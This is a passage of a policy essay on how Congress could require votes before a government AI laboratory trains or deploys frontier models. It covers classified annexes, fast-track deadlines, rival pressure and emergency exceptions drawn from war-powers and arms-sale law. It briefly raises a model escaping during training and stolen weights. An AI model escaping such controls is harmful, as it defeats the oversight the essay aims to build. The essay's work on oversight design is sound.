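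George W. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, treated an annex as "advisory" because the law mentioned it without incorporating it. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, similarly wrote in a letter printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI* that in the intelligence laws only the annex's table of authorised sums has the force of law, and that agencies ordinarily follow the rest as a courtesy. A congressional staff member agreed with him about the law but considered the whole annex "binding in practical terms", since agencies do follow it and the same committees will write next year's bill.

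Therefore, an annex to the laboratory's approval could probably bind the executive if Congress finished it before voting, sent it to the president with the resolution, and expressly made it part of the law. The public text could also include a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word.

Rudesill would allow secret law only if it never gives the government more power than the public would expect from reading the published law and never creates a crime. Under those conditions, the annex could tighten the resolution's public limits but not loosen them, and prosecutors could not charge an engineer with breaking a rule that appeared only in the annex. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, wants courts to adopt a "clear statement rule" against secret law. Under such rules, judges generally refuse to read a power into a statute unless Congress has spelled it out.

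### Three ways to write the resolution

Congress could put almost all the details in a classified annex. The public resolution might provide only that the energy secretary "may carry out the training run described in the classified annex dated 1 March 2027". The annex would specify the site, the number of computing operations, the security measures protecting the model weights and the test results that would stop the run. This would reveal little to the public and let Congress set precise conditions. But most members would probably vote without reading the annex, and voters could not tell what their representatives had approved.

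If the executive's lawyers later decided that the annex was only advisory, the laboratory would keep its public permission but no longer be bound by the secret limits. The resolution should therefore state that the permission lasts only while the laboratory obeys the annex, and ends if any part of the annex turns out to have no legal force.

A second design puts every limit and safeguard in the public text and leaves the secrets to briefings.

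> The Secretary of Energy may carry out one training run of no more than 7×10²⁶ operations, ending by 30 September 2027. Testers who report to Congress shall examine the model at 10²⁶ operations and at each doubling after that. If they find a listed ability, training shall stop. This resolution permits no use of the model except testing.

Members could learn in a closed session how the laboratory protects its model weights and how its latest model behaved in testing, then vote on terms that are public. Congress did much the same in 2018, when it approved the W76-2 warhead in one public sentence without publishing the design. The drawback is that a public law cannot require a particular defence against theft without revealing it to potential thieves.

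The third design is to let a committee decide. For example, the statute could ban the run until both intelligence committees consented in a secret vote. The members are used to handling secrets, and they could act within days. But their consent would make a banned run legal, which would change the law without a vote of the full chambers or the president's signature. That is unconstitutional under *Chadha*. The Congressional Research Service's definition of a legislative veto covers this design because it includes cases where "some component of Congress" stops an executive action by "failing to approve" it.

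Under the model clause, a committee can also lawfully delay the laboratory by not acting on the resolution, because only a later law can lift the ban. Under the third design, a president would probably inform the committees and go ahead without waiting for an answer. In his 2003 statement, George W. Bush read a rule about committee requests for moving defence funds as requiring "solely" notification, and cited *Chadha*. If a court agreed, only a fallback like the one in the model clause would keep the ban in force.

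The second design is the best of the three, with a short classified annex for security measures that would fail if published. A committee could still do most of the secret work. It would study the full request, then publish its recommendation and vote count before the floor vote. From a 17 to 1 vote, other members would learn that the committee nearly all agreed, but not why the dissenter objected.

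### What a vote would reveal

A public vote reveals to foreign governments that the United States is planning a large training run, and roughly when. This probably gives away little for a machine with 100,000 chips, because the building and its power supply are hard to hide and the Energy Department has publicly announced a machine of that size. A vote on a secret project would reveal much more, because it would confirm that the project existed.

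Congress could make the details less precise, but this would weaken its control somewhat. A limit of 7×10²⁶ operations shows a rival almost exactly what the laboratory intends to do. Rounding the limit up to 10²⁷ would hide the plan better but let the laboratory train for about 145 days instead of 100.

A vote triggered by a test result is more sensitive. If testers found that a model below the computation threshold could help design a biological weapon, the laboratory would need a resolution to continue. A rival who saw an unexpected vote on a modest model could guess the reason and try to steal the weights. The public text should therefore not state which trigger applied, and the annex should contain the remaining details.

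Congress could avoid all of this by passing the resolution in secret. According to Rudesill, Congress briefly experimented with secret statutes around the time of the War of 1812 and has apparently not done so since. Secrecy would leave a rival unsure whether Congress had approved a run, but voters could not object to a run they had never heard of, and an engineer would have to take a supervisor's word for the approval.

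### Who controls access

Members of Congress need no security clearance because their office gives them access to secrets. Their staff need one, which the executive branch grants. For the most sensitive programs, the executive branch also decides in practice which members and staff get access. A senator who could read the laboratory's test results but not discuss them with an engineer she trusted would not understand them well.

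Presidents cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to defend their control over classified information. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, and the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a federal personnel board could not review the reasons for the refusal. The Court reasoned that the president's authority over national security secrets comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. But the case concerned a worker's appeal, and no statute required the Navy to show anything to Congress. The Court also noted that judges are reluctant to interfere in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". *Egan* is therefore weaker support for withholding facts from Congress than presidents suggest.

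Presidents still claim the power to withhold privileged information from Congress. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) listed 25 sections of the law that required him to send Congress such information, including national security secrets and records of internal deliberations, and asserted a power to withhold it. He also wrote that he would carry out a section requiring clearances for certain people only as far as it was consistent with his authority over sensitive information.

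An approval requirement lets Congress respond without having to win this argument. If the president withholds the laboratory's test results, either chamber can refuse approval, whereas under the notice rules the executive can often give an incomplete account and proceed.

This bargaining power has two weaknesses. A majority loyal to the president might approve the run without asking for the facts. Officials could also choose what to send, stressing a rival's progress and leaving out a test that went badly, and members would not know what to ask for. The statute could reduce the second problem by requiring the testers to send Congress their full results, unedited by the laboratory or the White House.

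### A research office for Congress

Even complete test results are of little use to members who cannot interpret them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that legislatures often lack both access and capacity. It suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. It also suggests enabling the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine more national security uses of AI.

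O'Keefe proposes creating a Congressional AI Research Office. He thinks Congress should not rely on the Commerce Department's AI testing centre for advice, because the centre is part of the executive branch, which Congress would be checking. The office would have a permanent group of technical experts, with more money for the majority party's staff and protection for the minority's. Some staff would hold clearances and use secure computers to assess classified systems. Members of Congress could visit to try a prototype. A sceptical senator considering the laboratory's deployment request, for example, might spend an hour asking the model to draft orders that it is supposed to refuse.

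O'Keefe expects the office to run some of its own tests but to rely heavily on tests by outside groups and the executive. Its main task would then be to judge whether those tests were sound. A small staff can do this if it sees the raw results and can ask for a test to be repeated on the laboratory's machine. If it sees only a summary, it will be able to judge the tests little better than the members it advises.

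If the staff is divided by party, the two teams might also give opposite accounts of the same test, and members would then believe their own side. The shared nonpartisan staff should therefore report what the model did, and the party staffs should argue about whether the risk is acceptable. However, O'Keefe would give the shared staff only the less partisan work, and reporting test results might not count as such if a president's flagship project became a party issue.

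The executive could also keep information from the office by delaying its staff's clearances. Congress could respond by treating a request as incomplete until named staff had access, so that the laboratory could not get a vote until they were cleared. Protecting the office from Congress itself is harder. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment published a detailed study of where to base the MX missile, and it still lost its funding 14 years later. An AI office could also lose its funding if it repeatedly gave the majority unwelcome findings, because Congress would set its budget every year.

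## Whether Congress could decide in time

Expert advice helps members only if they can vote before the plan is out of date. Congress has occasionally passed a law in a day, but it often takes most of a year to pass the annual defence bill. The leading AI companies release better models every few months. A deadline in the statute could shorten the decision to about 50 days, and the laboratory could avoid much of that delay by asking early.

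### How fast AI moves

The laboratory's 100 days is a normal length for a large training run. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 90 for Grok 3. Runs grew much longer in the early 2020s (GPT-3 took 15 days), but Epoch AI thinks anything over about nine months is wasteful, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

New models arrive more often than these figures suggest, since a company can prepare several at once and can improve an old model without retraining it from scratch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Progress also seems to have sped up this year. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early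 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, double about every 110 days. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, that figure would grow by about 46% during a 60-day review, to about 39 hours, and would roughly triple during a six-month review, to about 86 hours.

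The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put the growth over 60 days between 41% and 52%. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long people need could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

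Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as those Google reports for its own. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, Congress has more time than the doubling rate implies. But two and a half months is still short, and members would still be judging a plan based on one generation of models while the next was coming out.

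### How fast Congress moves

Ordinary bills have no usual timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the process as "rarely predictable". Most bills never become law, and any still pending in Congress at the end of its two-year term expire.

Congress passes some ordinary bills quickly. The Laken Riley Act requires immigration authorities to detain certain non-citizens arrested for crimes such as burglary. The House gave it final approval by 263 votes to 156, according to the legislation-tracking company Quorum, and Trump signed it on 29 January 2025, 26 days after the new Congress met. The House had passed an earlier version the previous year, so many members already knew the bill.

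The table compares several laws, and the MX votes of 1985, with METR's doubling time.

| Decision | Period counted | Days | Growth in time horizons at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Introduction to signature | Under 1 | Under 1% |
| Authorisation of military force, 2001 | 11 September attacks to signature | 7 | 5% |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Treasury's proposal to signature | 13 | 9% |
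| MX resolutions, 1985 | Reagan's report to the last House vote | 24 | 16% |
| Laken Riley Act, 2025 | Opening of Congress to signature | 26 | 18% |
| Annual defence law, 2018 | Introduction to signature | 122 | More than double |
| Annual defence law, 2023 | Introduction to signature | 248 | Nearly fivefold |

The laboratory could not rely on the defence bill. If its request missed one year's bill, the laboratory might have to wait a year for the next, and horizons would grow about tenfold in that time.

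Congress passed its fastest laws in crises and examined them very little. In 1933 most representatives voted on the banking bill without seeing a copy. In 2008 the House rejected the first version of the bank rescue by 228 to 205, share prices fell sharply, and four days later the House passed a revised version. A request to train a model would not normally put Congress under that kind of pressure. Congress approved the India agreement in 13 days without a crisis over nuclear trade, but moving that fast required the goodwill of nearly everyone involved.

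### Forcing a vote

An expedited procedure removes the steps where a resolution usually stalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or “Fast-Track” Legislative Procedures* lists the usual parts of such a procedure.

The MX rules had most of the fast-track features: a deadline for committees, a right to floor time, a limit on debate that ruled out a filibuster, and a ban on amendments. Where discharge is automatic, a committee that misses its deadline loses control of the resolution without anyone having to make a motion. A "hookup" rule requires the second chamber to take up the version the first has passed.

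Not every such law has all these parts, and omitting one would matter for the laboratory's request. With automatic discharge but no right to floor time, for example, the resolution would leave the committee, but House leaders could decline to schedule it.

Members could still get safeguards added despite a ban on amendments if committees saw the laboratory's plan in draft. Congress votes on some trade agreements under such a ban, but committees often review a draft of the bill first and tell the president what they want changed. The laboratory could likewise send the committees a draft of its plan, and the time limit for Congress to decide would start only when the laboratory sent the final one.

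The deadline in any such procedure binds a chamber only while the chamber wants it to. Congress enacts these procedures as rules of the House and Senate, and each chamber is free to "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures*. In April 2008, for example, President Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia under a law that guaranteed a vote. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to switch off the timetable, and Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. In March 2025 House Republicans wanted to avoid a vote on ending the national emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs. The law gave a committee a fixed number of calendar days to act, so the House resolved that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day.

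Stopping the clock helped the president in 2025 because the emergency continued while nobody voted. It would hurt him if the law required Congress to approve a training run, since the run would stay illegal until Congress acted. A House majority that did not want to be seen refusing the laboratory could stop the clock instead, though members would at least have to vote publicly to do so.

Even a procedure that works as written cannot force a yes, because either chamber can vote the plan down on schedule.

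The special procedure should also stay open until each chamber has held a final vote. Such procedures often last for a limited time, after which Congress can pass the resolution only under its regular rules (Congressional Research Service, 2001). If the procedure ended on day 60, a request that needed a simple majority in the Senate that day would need 60 votes on day 61, which would give opponents a good reason to stall.

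### A timetable for the laboratory

Suppose the statute gives Congress's research office a week to confirm that the request is complete, the committees three weeks to study it, each chamber in turn ten days to vote, and the president two days to sign. The process then takes 50 days. Congress has set itself shorter deadlines. Under the 2008 bank rescue, it had 15 days to stop the Treasury from using the second half of the $700 billion.

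Suppose also that the request arrives on 1 July and that the clock stops when Congress is away for more than three days. In the last column, members leave after 30 July and return on 7 September, a recess of 38 days.

| Step | Day | No recess | Summer recess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | 0 | 1 July | 1 July |
| Research office confirms it is complete | 7 | 8 July | 8 July |
| Committees report the resolution or lose it | 28 | 29 July | 29 July |
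| House votes | 38 | 8 August | 15 September |
| Senate votes on the House's text | 48 | 18 August | 25 September |
| President signs and training starts | 50 | 20 August | 27 September |
| 100-day run ends | 150 | 28 November | 5 January |

Without any review, the run would end on 9 October. The recess lengthens the delay from 50 days to 88. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow by about 74% during the longer delay, instead of 37%.

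Changing how the statute counts days would do little about the recess. Legislative days would be worse than calendar days. A new legislative day starts each time the House meets after adjourning, and nobody can know in advance how many there will be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House*. House leaders could stretch the deadline by adjourning less often. If the statute counted every calendar day, the House deadline would fall on 8 August, during the recess, and the training run would remain illegal if the House missed it. A better rule would let the research office and the committees work through the summer and require both chambers to vote within three days of returning. Training could then start around 12 September.

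The two days for signature are also optimistic. After both chambers pass a resolution, their officers must prepare the official copy and send it to the president. The Constitution sets no deadline for sending it, and delays are common enough that the Congressional Research Service has written a report on them, *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval*. The president then has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays. A president who wanted the run would sign at once, but House or Senate leaders who had opposed it could delay sending the resolution. The statute should therefore give them a deadline too.

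The laboratory could avoid nearly all of this by filing early. If its chips will be ready on 1 July, it can send the request on 12 May, while the machine is being built, and still start on 1 July.

The laboratory can't request deployment until it has the test results, so with a 50-day review the model would reach users at least 150 days after training started. If the chips stood idle for those 50 days, the lost computing time would be worth $360 million at the price assumed earlier. In practice the laboratory would use the chips for experiments below the training threshold.

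### One run, one year or one stage at a time

A separate vote on each run gives members recent evidence and a single decision to make. But if the laboratory matched the companies' pace of a new run every two and a half months, it would send Congress about five training requests a year. With 50 days for each, members would be considering a training request about two-thirds of the time, in addition to deployment requests. The fourth training request would probably get much less attention than the first. Members also give up any say over what happens during a run unless testers find a listed ability.

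Congress could instead approve a range of runs for a fixed period. For example, a resolution might allow three runs within a year, none above 7×10²⁶ operations. This would help the laboratory plan, but Congress would give up its say over the second and third runs, which would differ from the first. Epoch AI estimates that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. A run in December could therefore achieve as much as one about three times its size would have achieved in January, and the evidence members saw in January would describe much weaker models. Six-month periods would reduce the problem, as would a rule ending permission for all remaining runs if a model shows any listed ability. Period approval makes more sense for small changes to a deployment, such as giving an approved model to another office for the same work.

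Staged approval lets Congress see test results from a partly trained model before it decides whether to allow the rest of the training. The laboratory's machine reaches 10²⁶ operations after 14.5 days and 4×10²⁶ after 58. The first resolution could permit training up to 4×10²⁶. Testers would examine the model at 10²⁶ and send Congress their results, leaving it about 43 days to vote on further training while the machine kept running. A 40-day version of the expedited procedure would just fit, provided that no recess fell in that period. If Congress had not voted by then, staff could save the weights, stop training, and resume after the vote.

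The drawback is that members would be judging a model after only about a seventh of its planned training, and it could later acquire the abilities that worried them most. By day 58 the laboratory would also have spent about $418 million on computation. Still, members would learn more from an early test than from a forecast made before training. For a project that makes one or two very large runs a year, the best compromise would probably be a vote before each run and a second vote partway through the largest. A laboratory that planned five runs a year would need period approval for the smaller ones.

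### Whether delay hands the lead to a rival

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but opposes stopping it, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Opponents of a congressional vote can take this worry further, but they would have to show that a rival is close behind, that a review would slow the whole country and not just one laboratory, that the rival would not slow down as well, and that coming second would be a disaster.

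Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But having more chips does not guarantee a long lead in time, because a rival that steals a model's weights does not need the chips that trained it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours slowing down far more than Amodei does, yet Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the American lead is nowhere near long enough for the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. A rival could well be close enough for a delay in Congress to matter. If the lead were six months, a 50-day delay would use up 27% of it, and the 88 days with a recess would use up nearly half.

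The claim that a review would slow the whole country is weaker. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic revealed a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Such a small effect is plausible because smaller-scale research continues during the wait and the later run benefits from it. If methods improve threefold a year, a 100-day run that starts 50 days late gets about 16% more from each operation, so it could reach its original target in 86 days.

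A national project might lose much more from waiting than Anthropic did. When one company waits, its American competitors carry on. If the government had taken over the leading companies or most of their chips, nobody else would be working at the frontier. Anthropic also chose to delay and could plan around it, while the laboratory would not know when Congress would vote or what it would decide.

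The biggest difference is that the approval requirement would keep a finished model out of the laboratory's own research until Congress approved its use. Amodei has proposed a similar rule for companies, which would legally require them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay exceeds 60 days because the wait applies to every new model, and each one helps to build the next. These estimates are very uncertain, and they are not independent, since they share a model. But they suggest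 that the vote on deployment would delay the country far more than the vote on training.

A delay by Congress might also slow the rival to some extent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress also slows China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from or steal. This applies less to the laboratory, because outsiders could not send questions to a model on a classified network and so could not distil it, whether or not Congress had delayed it. They might still steal the model, but only once it existed, so delaying its training would also delay any theft.

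The harm of coming second depends on what the winner has built. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would continue as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Both would accept some loss of speed in exchange for safety, but they disagree about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. A 50-day review of one project would not satisfy Lifland, and it would not obviously conflict with what Amodei wants.

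The argument about rivals therefore supports short deadlines, early filing, and letting the laboratory use a new model in limited research while Congress considers wider uses. It is a poor reason to drop the training vote, which need not delay the laboratory at all if Congress approves. A rival might sometimes be so close that even 50 days would be too long, and a statute could let the president act before approval in such cases.

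## What an emergency exception would allow

An emergency exception lets the executive act before Congress approves, in circumstances the statute describes. It can take three forms. A waiver lifts the approval requirement once the president certifies that an emergency exists. Temporary authority lets the president act immediately but lapses after a set time unless Congress extends it. Under a contingency permission, Congress decides in advance which events justify early action and what officials may do in each. Existing laws on arms sales, war, national emergencies and surveillance show how presidents use such clauses.

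### A waiver for arms sales

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of a large arms sale 30 days before completing it, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can pass a joint resolution against the sale during that time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the president can skip the wait by stating that "an emergency exists" that requires the sale immediately. He must send Congress a "detailed justification", but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

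In May 2019 the first Trump administration used the waiver for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both chambers passed three resolutions to block some of these transfers. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Biden administration used the waiver for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, and twice in December 2023 for sales to Israel worth more than $250 million. The Stimson Center still described the waiver then as "rarely used".

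The second Trump administration used it for Israel in February 2025, and on a much larger scale during the war with Iran. Responsible Statecraft reports a sale of nearly $660 million to Israel on 6 March 2026 and at least $16.5 billion in sales to three Arab states two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved another $25.8 billion for five countries on 1 May, three times the amount first announced. These sales totaled about $43 billion over eight weeks.

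Representative Gregory Meeks said in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats that only one of the May cases contained weapons ready for immediate export. The Gulf states obviously needed air defences, but the sale of weapons that are not yet built can usually wait another 30 days.

The same waiver would weaken an approval requirement much more than it weakens the review of arms sales. An arms sale goes ahead unless Congress stops it, and Congress has never blocked one with a disapproval resolution, so the waiver mostly takes away Congress's time to review the sale. Under an approval requirement, a waiver would lift the ban on the laboratory's training run, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to stop it.

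Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act lets the president waive the arms export rules for sales "vital" to US security, but only for up to $750 million of cash sales a year. A similar cap on chips or operations would at least keep a waiver from covering the whole project.

### The 60-day limit on hostilities

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 works like a grant of temporary authority, although it states that it gives the president no new power to use force. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that he must withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the action or extended the deadline. He can take 30 more days if the forces need that time to leave safely.

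Under the War Powers Resolution, forces have to leave if Congress does not authorize them to stay by the deadline. An emergency exception for AGI should have the same default, so the laboratory would have to stop unless Congress acts. But the Resolution does not define "hostilities", and presidents have avoided the deadline by arguing that there were none.

In 2011 President Obama joined a NATO air campaign in Libya and continued past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the decision before the Senate in *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011). He called "hostilities" an "ambiguous term of art", according to Lawfare. He argued that the operation fell outside the term because the mission, the risk to American troops, the chance of escalation and the means used were all limited. Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal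 Counsel, had told Obama that the operation did count as hostilities, according to JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution*. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against a bill to restrict its funding, and the campaign continued until October.

The Trump administration took a similar view of its strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean. It notified Congress of the first strike on 4 September 2025. According to the Daily Herald, as the 60 days ran out, the head of OLC said that the strikes, which had killed dozens of people, were not hostilities, so the administration would seek neither an extension nor approval. If low risk to American personnel helps exempt an operation from the law, a cyberattack that a model carries out from a domestic data centre would hardly ever count as hostilities.

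The dispute in the war with Iran was over when the 60 days had stopped. The war began on 28 February 2026. On 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", citing a ceasefire he had ordered on 7 April, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). The Navy was still blockading Iran, and the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026) argued that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities. A week later, American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An official said the strikes did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

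In July, Trump notified Congress that hostilities with Iran had resumed on the 7th. Zengerle (2026) reports in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* that his administration treated the letter as opening a new 60-day window. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) lists this "renewed clock" among several ways around the deadline.

Congress objected, but slowly. Nine resolutions failed before majorities in both chambers turned against the war, according to Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*. The House passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw on 3 June, by 215 to 208, and the Senate followed on 23 June, by 50 to 48. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) notes that the two chambers had never before both passed such a directive. The Senate vote came 115 days after the war began, so the laboratory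 could have finished its 100-day run by then. The measure was a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president, and the White House replied that it had no force of law, which is probably correct under *Chadha*.

The House voted again on 23 July to stop the war, by 214 to 208 (Jalonick, *Some House Republicans defect to again pass resolution*, 2026), but the Senate blocked a similar measure the same day. The Senate rejected another on 24 September, by 50 to 49. If one absent Democrat had voted for it, Vice President Vance could have broken the tie against it, as he had on a resolution about Venezuela (DeCamp, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The Senate rejected another on 19 November, after Republicans had lost the midterms (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, 2026).

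The laboratory could copy the ceasefire argument by stopping the chips for a day, declaring the training run over, and resuming from the saved weights with a new 60-day limit. The limit should therefore start at an event recorded in machine logs, such as the first operation above the threshold, and keep running through any pause.

### Emergencies that never end

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can activate well over 100 emergency powers that Congress has written into other laws. He does so by declaring an emergency and naming the powers he will use. This resembles a contingency permission in that Congress has decided in advance what he may do, but the Act doesn't define an emergency, so the president decides when the powers apply.

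A declaration expires after a year, but the president can renew it with a notice. Presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act by late 2025, and about half were still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest of these in November 1979 in response to the hostage crisis in Tehran, and every president since has renewed it.

The National Emergencies Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha*, Congress changed this to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency to build more of a border wall than Congress had agreed to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency by law in April 2023, but Biden had already planned to end it a month later.

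In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) writes that presidents have often tried to turn emergency powers into "blank checks". The annual expiry date does little to prevent this, because the president can extend the emergency alone. Under an exception for the laboratory, only Congress should be able to extend an emergency.

### Surveillance before a court order

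The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 has a stricter exception. The government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance without an order, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for one within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it heard as evidence.

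The emergency justifies only a delay in outside review. The attorney general must already have the facts that would justify an ordinary order, and someone outside the executive branch soon checks those facts. The Arms Export Control Act has no such check.

Even this exception has grown. In 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate that he had approved more than 170 emergency requests in 2002, over three times the total for the 23 years before the September 11 attacks. Congress has also lengthened the deadline, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. But a court still has to approve any surveillance that continues beyond the deadline.

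A judge can rule on a wiretap request much faster than 535 members of Congress can decide on an AI system. Congress could still act within a week, as it did when it authorised military force seven days after the September 11 attacks.

### What can be undone

A short deadline protects Congress only if stopping at the deadline undoes most of what officials have done. Model weights make this difficult because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. If the laboratory sends copies to 12 military bases and Congress then refuses approval, officials can order the bases to delete them but cannot prove that nobody kept one.

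| Act before approval | What officials can do if Congress refuses | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training at one site | Stop the run, and seal or delete the weights | Money spent and what staff learned |
| Answering requests from the laboratory's own machine | Close the users' accounts | Decisions that users made with the answers |
| Repairing software flaws | Usually restore the earlier software | Harm from a bad repair in the meantime |
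| Copying weights to other sites | Order deletion | Copies that somebody hid or stole |
| Training another model on the outputs | Delete that model, if they can trace it | Skills passed on to models they cannot trace |
| An attack on a foreign network, an arrest or a military strike | Stop further operations | The completed operation |

Sealing means encrypting every copy of the weights and giving the key to someone outside the laboratory. It lets training resume if Congress later agrees, whereas deletion wastes the whole run. Neither helps if a spy steals the weights or the model escapes during training, so an exception should never relax the security rules or waive the tests.

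An emergency exception can reasonably allow, for a short time, acts that officials can reverse. A time limit is nearly useless for irreversible acts because the harm may be complete on the first day.

### A rival deploys a stronger system

Suppose Congress has three drafts of an emergency exception. The waiver draft permits any covered act if the president certifies that national security requires it. The temporary draft permits any covered act for 60 days. The contingency draft permits only the acts it lists, and only in the events it lists.

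Suppose intelligence agencies report that a foreign government has started using a system stronger than any American one, and the president wants to start the laboratory's run immediately instead of waiting 50 days for Congress. Under the waiver, the laboratory could finish the run and hand the model to the military without any vote. Under the temporary draft, the laboratory could perform about 4.1×10²⁶ operations, four times the training threshold, and send the unfinished model to military bases before the permission lapsed.

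The contingency draft is hard to write for this case. Members would depend on secret intelligence to judge whether the foreign system was stronger, and a rival might stay ahead for years, so the emergency might never end.

A new training run is also a slow response to an emergency, because it produces nothing usable for about three months. The president can call Congress back from a recess and ask for a quick vote. The exception should at most let training begin while Congress considers the request. Thirty days would be enough for a vote as fast as the one on the MX missile, which took 24 days. If Congress refused, the laboratory would have wasted about $216 million of computation, but staff could seal the weights.

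The president might instead want to give the military a finished model that Congress has not approved. This would help sooner but be much harder to reverse. The exception should not allow it merely because a rival is ahead.

### A cyberattack

Suppose a cyberattack is shutting down hospitals and power stations. The laboratory has a finished model that could find and repair the software flaws behind the attack in hours. Testers have examined the model, but Congress has not approved it. This is the strongest case for an exception because the attack is sudden and visible, people could die during a delay, and the repairs might be finished before Congress could meet.

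The waiver and the temporary draft would both allow the repairs, but they would also let the model attack foreign networks, and 60 days is far longer than such an attack needs. A contingency permission can allow the repairs without the attacks. The model could repair only systems whose owners agree, and it would run on the laboratory's own machine so that no utility receives a copy of the weights. If the president thought the best defence was to disable the attackers' servers, he could still order that with tools he is already allowed to use, but the exception should not add an unapproved model to those tools.

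### A run that supposedly cannot stop

Suppose that on day 95 of an approved training run, testers find that the model can help design a biological weapon, and the statute requires the laboratory to stop. Its managers reply that stopping would be dangerous because they need five more days to finish teaching the model what to refuse. The waiver would let them continue for as long as the president wished, while the temporary draft would give them 60 days.

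The exception should not cover training that is supposedly too dangerous to stop, because the argument for including it is weak. Developers save the weights regularly so that they can resume after a hardware failure, and a model that nobody is running cannot do anything. A thief who stole the unfinished weights would get a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, but could probably train the refusals out of the finished model too.

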